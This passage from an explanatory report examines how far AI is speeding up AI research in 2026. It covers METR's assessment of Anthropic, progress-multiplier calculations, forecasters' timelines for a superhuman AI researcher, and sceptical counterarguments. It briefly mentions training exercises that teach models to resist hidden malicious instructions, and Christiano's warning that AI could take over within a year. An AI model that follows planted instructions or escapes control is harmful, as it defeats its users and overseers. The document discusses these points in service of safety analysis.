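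Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, answers that AI research itself depends on unrecorded experience. Choosing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running huge computing clusters all take practice. Some of the knowledge AI needs is in experts' heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, the first useful recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

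Money can't always buy the missing knowledge quickly. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training exercises for leading AI companies. Some of these exercises teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and designing them takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems. Only a limited number of these people are available to hire, and he warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

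The TSMC example matters less for a takeoff driven by software, because that can begin with existing chips. Reed's point about research judgement is harder to answer. A laboratory can record every experiment its AIs run, and a fast laboratory would build up a large record. But if it takes a year to find out whether a research direction works, thinking 50 times as fast doesn't bring the result any sooner. Davidson's comparison with human learners shows that better learning is possible, but it doesn't show how long that would take to discover.

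A shortage of data could also make a takeoff uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, while its other abilities lag because they depend on data that algorithms can't supply. Software progress could then accelerate for some time without producing superintelligence.

### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

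Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have got most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. Besides randomising computing budgets, they suggest testing whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. They would also measure how much past software progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. If most of it came from data, they would consider a software explosion less likely. Few organisations have enough chips to run the most informative tests, which require training runs at the largest scale.

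In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed a randomised trial of labour and computing power among the evidence needed from AI companies. Such a trial would be expensive, so the paper suggests using AI agents in place of human teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

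Several groups have since March 2026 published smaller tests of how research changes with the number of AI agents:

- *AIRA_2* (2026) compared one, two, four and eight agents over 72 hours and fitted a formula to their results. The formula has diminishing returns built in, so the fit is weak evidence for them.
- *AutoScientists* (2026) let teams of agents improve the training of a small language model, a task close to the one Trammell proposed. They found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. The first improvement was one that the single agent never tried. The final difference in the model's performance was only about 0.5%.
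- *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had agents write faster programs for chips. When the agents shared their experience and took specialised roles, their programs took 1.9–27.5% less time to run than programs from agents exploring independently.
- *ENPIRE* (2026) found that more agents discovered good methods for controlling robots sooner. Every added agent came with its own robot, so the capacity for experiments grew along with the labour.
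- *Agensh* (2026) raised the number of agents from 1 to 128, which improved their average score by about 49%. They were reproducing existing software, a job that needs far fewer computing-heavy experiments than AI research.

The results of *AutoScientists* and *AReaL-RSI* support the view that organisation can make experiments more productive. None of the five papers estimates the elasticity, because a higher score or a faster program isn't the same as faster research.

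A comparison by Jaffe and Sherburn comes closer. They kept the limit on computing time for experiments fixed and made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer. It generally had to do at least 200,000 tokens of work between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model became 1.38 times as efficient with computing time, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

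## How much is AI speeding up AI research in 2026?

Measuring how much faster a whole company's research is going requires records of how quickly its models improve, how much computing power it uses and what its researchers do. Experiments with a few agents on a small task aren't enough. AI companies keep most of these records secret, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its own.

### METR's study of Anthropic

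METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after work that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, headcount and code, internal surveys, and data on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models. Its staff also held about 15 interviews with key employees, according to long extracts in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

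METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the study shared this judgement, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It rests partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

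The main publishable evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, scores rise almost as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate.

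This result depends on models the public hasn't seen, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic estimated 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of tests and with some models left out. Rodriguez says in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version gave a pace about twice the old one.

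### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that extra chips didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement, because the company's training compute had not started growing faster. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but in METR's view none of them explains why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

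The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all research progress. If progress has doubled, the acceleration accounts for half of current progress, and AI accounts for 80% of that half, or 40% of the total. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. One researcher said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

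The scores began to rise faster around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This timing is consistent with AI speeding up research, but METR thinks other causes mattered most in those same months, so we can't infer much about AI's share from the timing alone.

METR's best evidence for the 80% is not public. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the roughly 100-page report METR gave it, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that the public has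 to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, so outsiders have good reason to trust the 1.9 more than the 80%.

### Reasons the true speed-up may be smaller

METR says one reason its figure could be too high is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, such as a coding problem with a right answer, and progress on messier work may have been slower. But the index can also miss progress. METR points out that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from 20 November, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

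The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace in the earlier example was 12 points a year rather than 10, then 19 points is a 1.6x speed-up.

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had done less than they had to prepare its models for the tests. Catching up would make the finding less important, since a company that is behind can use ideas that have already worked elsewhere. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

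Ord made the strongest objection to the index. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one. In the example, 5 of the 19 points would come from the bigger run, leaving an underlying rate of 14 points a year. Ord could be right even if growth in training compute has not sped up over the long run, because steady long-run growth can come in a few large steps.

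Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility about an early version of Mythos. If an unusually large amount of compute caused the jump, later models should improve more slowly as compute returns to its trend. Instead, adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which is some evidence against a one-off jump. But these models cover only a few months, and their training runs may have been large too.

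Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores aren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, but are the only part Anthropic left in. He is right about METR's reasoning, but people who can't see the rest of it can't assess it.

Another possible explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Ramez Naam's November 2026 post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's confident statement covers only training compute, but a company can also spend on experiments, staff and data. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

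### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company used in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

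"Productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, proposes a strict meaning for Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain: keeping its AI would have to be worth as much to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

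Code output is easier to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for quality. Eight times the code also doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. But when Kwa assumed that each line was as good as before, every model he tried gave a labour uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

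A survey by METR (2026), published in May, asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take isn't ten times as useful if the report needed only two. Respondents thought the gain in value had grown from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high.

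Greenblatt's rule of thumb converts labour uplift into a software progress multiplier by raising it to the power of 0.55, while Ho and Whitfill's spending estimate suggests a power of about one-third. If software normally supplies half of AI progress and hardware growth hasn't changed, the multiplier on overall progress is halfway between the software multiplier and 1.

| Reported gain, if it were true labour uplift | Size | Overall progress, power of 0.55 | Overall progress, power of one-third |
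|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Speed of work in METR's survey | 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's minimum from the amount of code | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

So even if the staff polls were accurate, a twelvefold uplift could mean that progress is only about twice as fast. The table can't show that the polls are accurate, because the result depends at least as much on the power chosen.

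### How much faster is software progress?

The same conversion works in reverse. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated from METR's study that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly what comes from crediting AI with 80% of the increase on the index (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The required software multiplier is then:

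1.7 = ½ × software multiplier + ½ × 1

software multiplier = 2.4

The 1 stands for hardware, which contributes as much progress as before.

| Total speed-up | Part due to AI, at 80% of the increase | Software multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 1.32 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (the index) | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Under Greenblatt's rule, a software multiplier of 2.4 requires a labour uplift of about 5. If the multiplier is instead the cube root of the uplift, the required uplift is about 14. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

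All of these figures compare 2026 with a period when Claude was already helping Anthropic's researchers a little, so the multiplier would be slightly higher compared with research without any AI. The software multiplier would also be higher if software normally supplies less than half of progress. If software supplies only 40%, an overall multiplier of 1.7 requires a software multiplier of 2.75.

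### Anthropic's threshold and other companies

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring activity within its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

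METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The uncertainty range on the index was 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below 2. McCandlish promised a report on the company's pace of progress and on where it stands against its own policy. Later in November, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

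Other companies describe something similar but have published less about their overall pace. *2027*, from the newsletter The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in a document dated 17 November. It also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill". Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected more of this over the next year. OpenAI's rating describes what the model can do, and the executives' remarks are hard to check, so neither shows how much faster research at either company has become.

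### Will the pace keep rising?

METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a serious one in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. It still sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further, and Rodriguez reports that METR can't rule out a much faster pace within six months.

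The finding matters most to the dispute over experiments. If a shortage of computing power limited progress to about twice the normal pace, as the lowest estimates from the wider economy suggest, Anthropic should already have been close to that limit, and METR might have seen signs of it. But a limit that applies only at 10 or 30 times the normal pace would not be detectable at twice the normal pace.

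### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November, five days after METR's study. The speed-up had surprised them. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. They estimated that the speed-up put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

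They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole research staff, would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty |
| Labour uplift | The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
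| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does keep following their trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point on Epoch's index adds more to AI's usefulness in research than the last | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, July 2027 if meaningful automation began only in the past year |
| Davidson's simple model | A software intelligence explosion happens and leads to superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
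| AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the speed-up of 1.7 count | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if AI keeps making research faster, though the second method's dates could instead be too early if staff overestimate their gains. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had used uplift to forecast when AI would take over coding. It subtracted 1 from the uplift before extending the trend, because an uplift of 1 means no help. A rise from 1.5 to 2 to 3 then counts as two doublings (0.5, 1, 2).

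In the last method, Lifland and colleagues used the model to produce many possible histories, each with different values for the model's uncertain inputs, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the forecast dates became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the histories they had kept.

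Filtering a model like this is reasonable if the model is sound and only its inputs were inaccurate. It's riskier here because the observed speed-up was so unlikely under the model. The few histories that remain may contain unusual combinations of inputs, and the model itself might be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

The methods use different trends, but they are also not fully independent, because several depend on Anthropic's own data or on METR's reading of it. If Ord's total of 1.4 is right and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the multiplier to match is 1.3 rather than 1.7.

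All the forecasters behind the update now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

Other forecasters also changed their minds. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and he said he had been seriously wrong. He said the study made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris put the chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance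 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, partly because small differences in how much AI speeds up progress greatly change when one would arrive.

### Christiano in 2018 and 2026

In November 2026, Christiano gave three days of talks about AI progress and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until researchers are much better at making AI safe and companies are much better at securing it.

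He made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in 2018, and this conflicts with only part of that earlier view. METR's findings fit his argument that AI would improve without large jumps. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people were still running its research, well before any AI could replace them. In October 2026, Anthropic could be near the first of the increasingly rapid doublings he described for the whole field, although METR studied only one company.

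Christiano's expectations about the economy have held up less well. He expected world output to double over four years before it doubled in one, and at least a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe. Output is growing by only about 3% in 2026, so it would have to grow by more than 80% in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of that year. A takeover by then would almost certainly come before the gradual acceleration he predicted, and would be much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. If Christiano wrote the reply that put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, he had already moved some way toward Yudkowsky's view.

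### The sceptical case

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies but doubts that it will run away. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop in which AI improves itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is enough. Davidson and Houlden's central value for r, a measure with the same kind of threshold, is 1.2.

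The two numbers differ partly because Naam used data on AI in 2026, while Davidson and Houlden estimated what would happen after AI had taken over all research. The loop should get stronger as AI does more of the research, so Naam's estimate is better evidence that an explosion had not begun by September than that one won't happen later. But he also argues that full automation alone wouldn't cause an explosion, because each improvement could still be harder to find than the last.

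METR's doubling doesn't show that the loop sustains itself either, because Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period. The study shows that AI helped Anthropic improve its models faster while the company was growing. To test the loop by itself, someone would have to hold Anthropic's chips and staff fixed and see whether progress still sped up.

Naam's most useful evidence comes from inside other companies. In September, OpenAI published figures on how often its models finished real research tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that over the first seven months of 2026 they succeeded on 80% of tasks of about 15 minutes, with little sign of improvement by July.

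On METR's tests, by contrast, an early version of Mythos succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours. Epoch's rule of thumb is that the length of task a model can do doubles with every five points on Epoch's index, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should manage about 4 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 11. Those are about 16 and 44 times as long as 15 minutes.

In November OpenAI published more data with a new method, and Google released a similar chart for one period. Naam puts the 80% task length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. He raised OpenAI's number to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. He estimates that the figures from Epoch's index are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's task length grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would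 suggest.

Some of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times skilled programmers who don't know the project, and an expert who does might finish up to 10 times faster. A task that counts as two and a half hours by METR's method could then count as 15 minutes inside OpenAI. A 10-fold difference in measurement would reduce the gap from 33 or 41 times to about 3 or 4 times.

AI could still speed up research a lot even if it can only handle short tasks. If a model fails one task in five, a researcher can check the result, correct it and try again, and can have several copies working at once. METR found this kind of assistance at Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that by August, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Naam notes that Claude took part in or led more than 90% of the tasks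 but completed none of them with full autonomy.

The short task lengths are a bigger problem for the forecasts than for METR's measurement. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A superhuman AI researcher would have to carry out projects that take people weeks or months. The 80% task length would have to double about every six weeks to get from 16 minutes to a month of work (about 160 hours) by the end of 2027. It might not need to reach a month if copies of the AI could check and correct each other's work as human researchers do.
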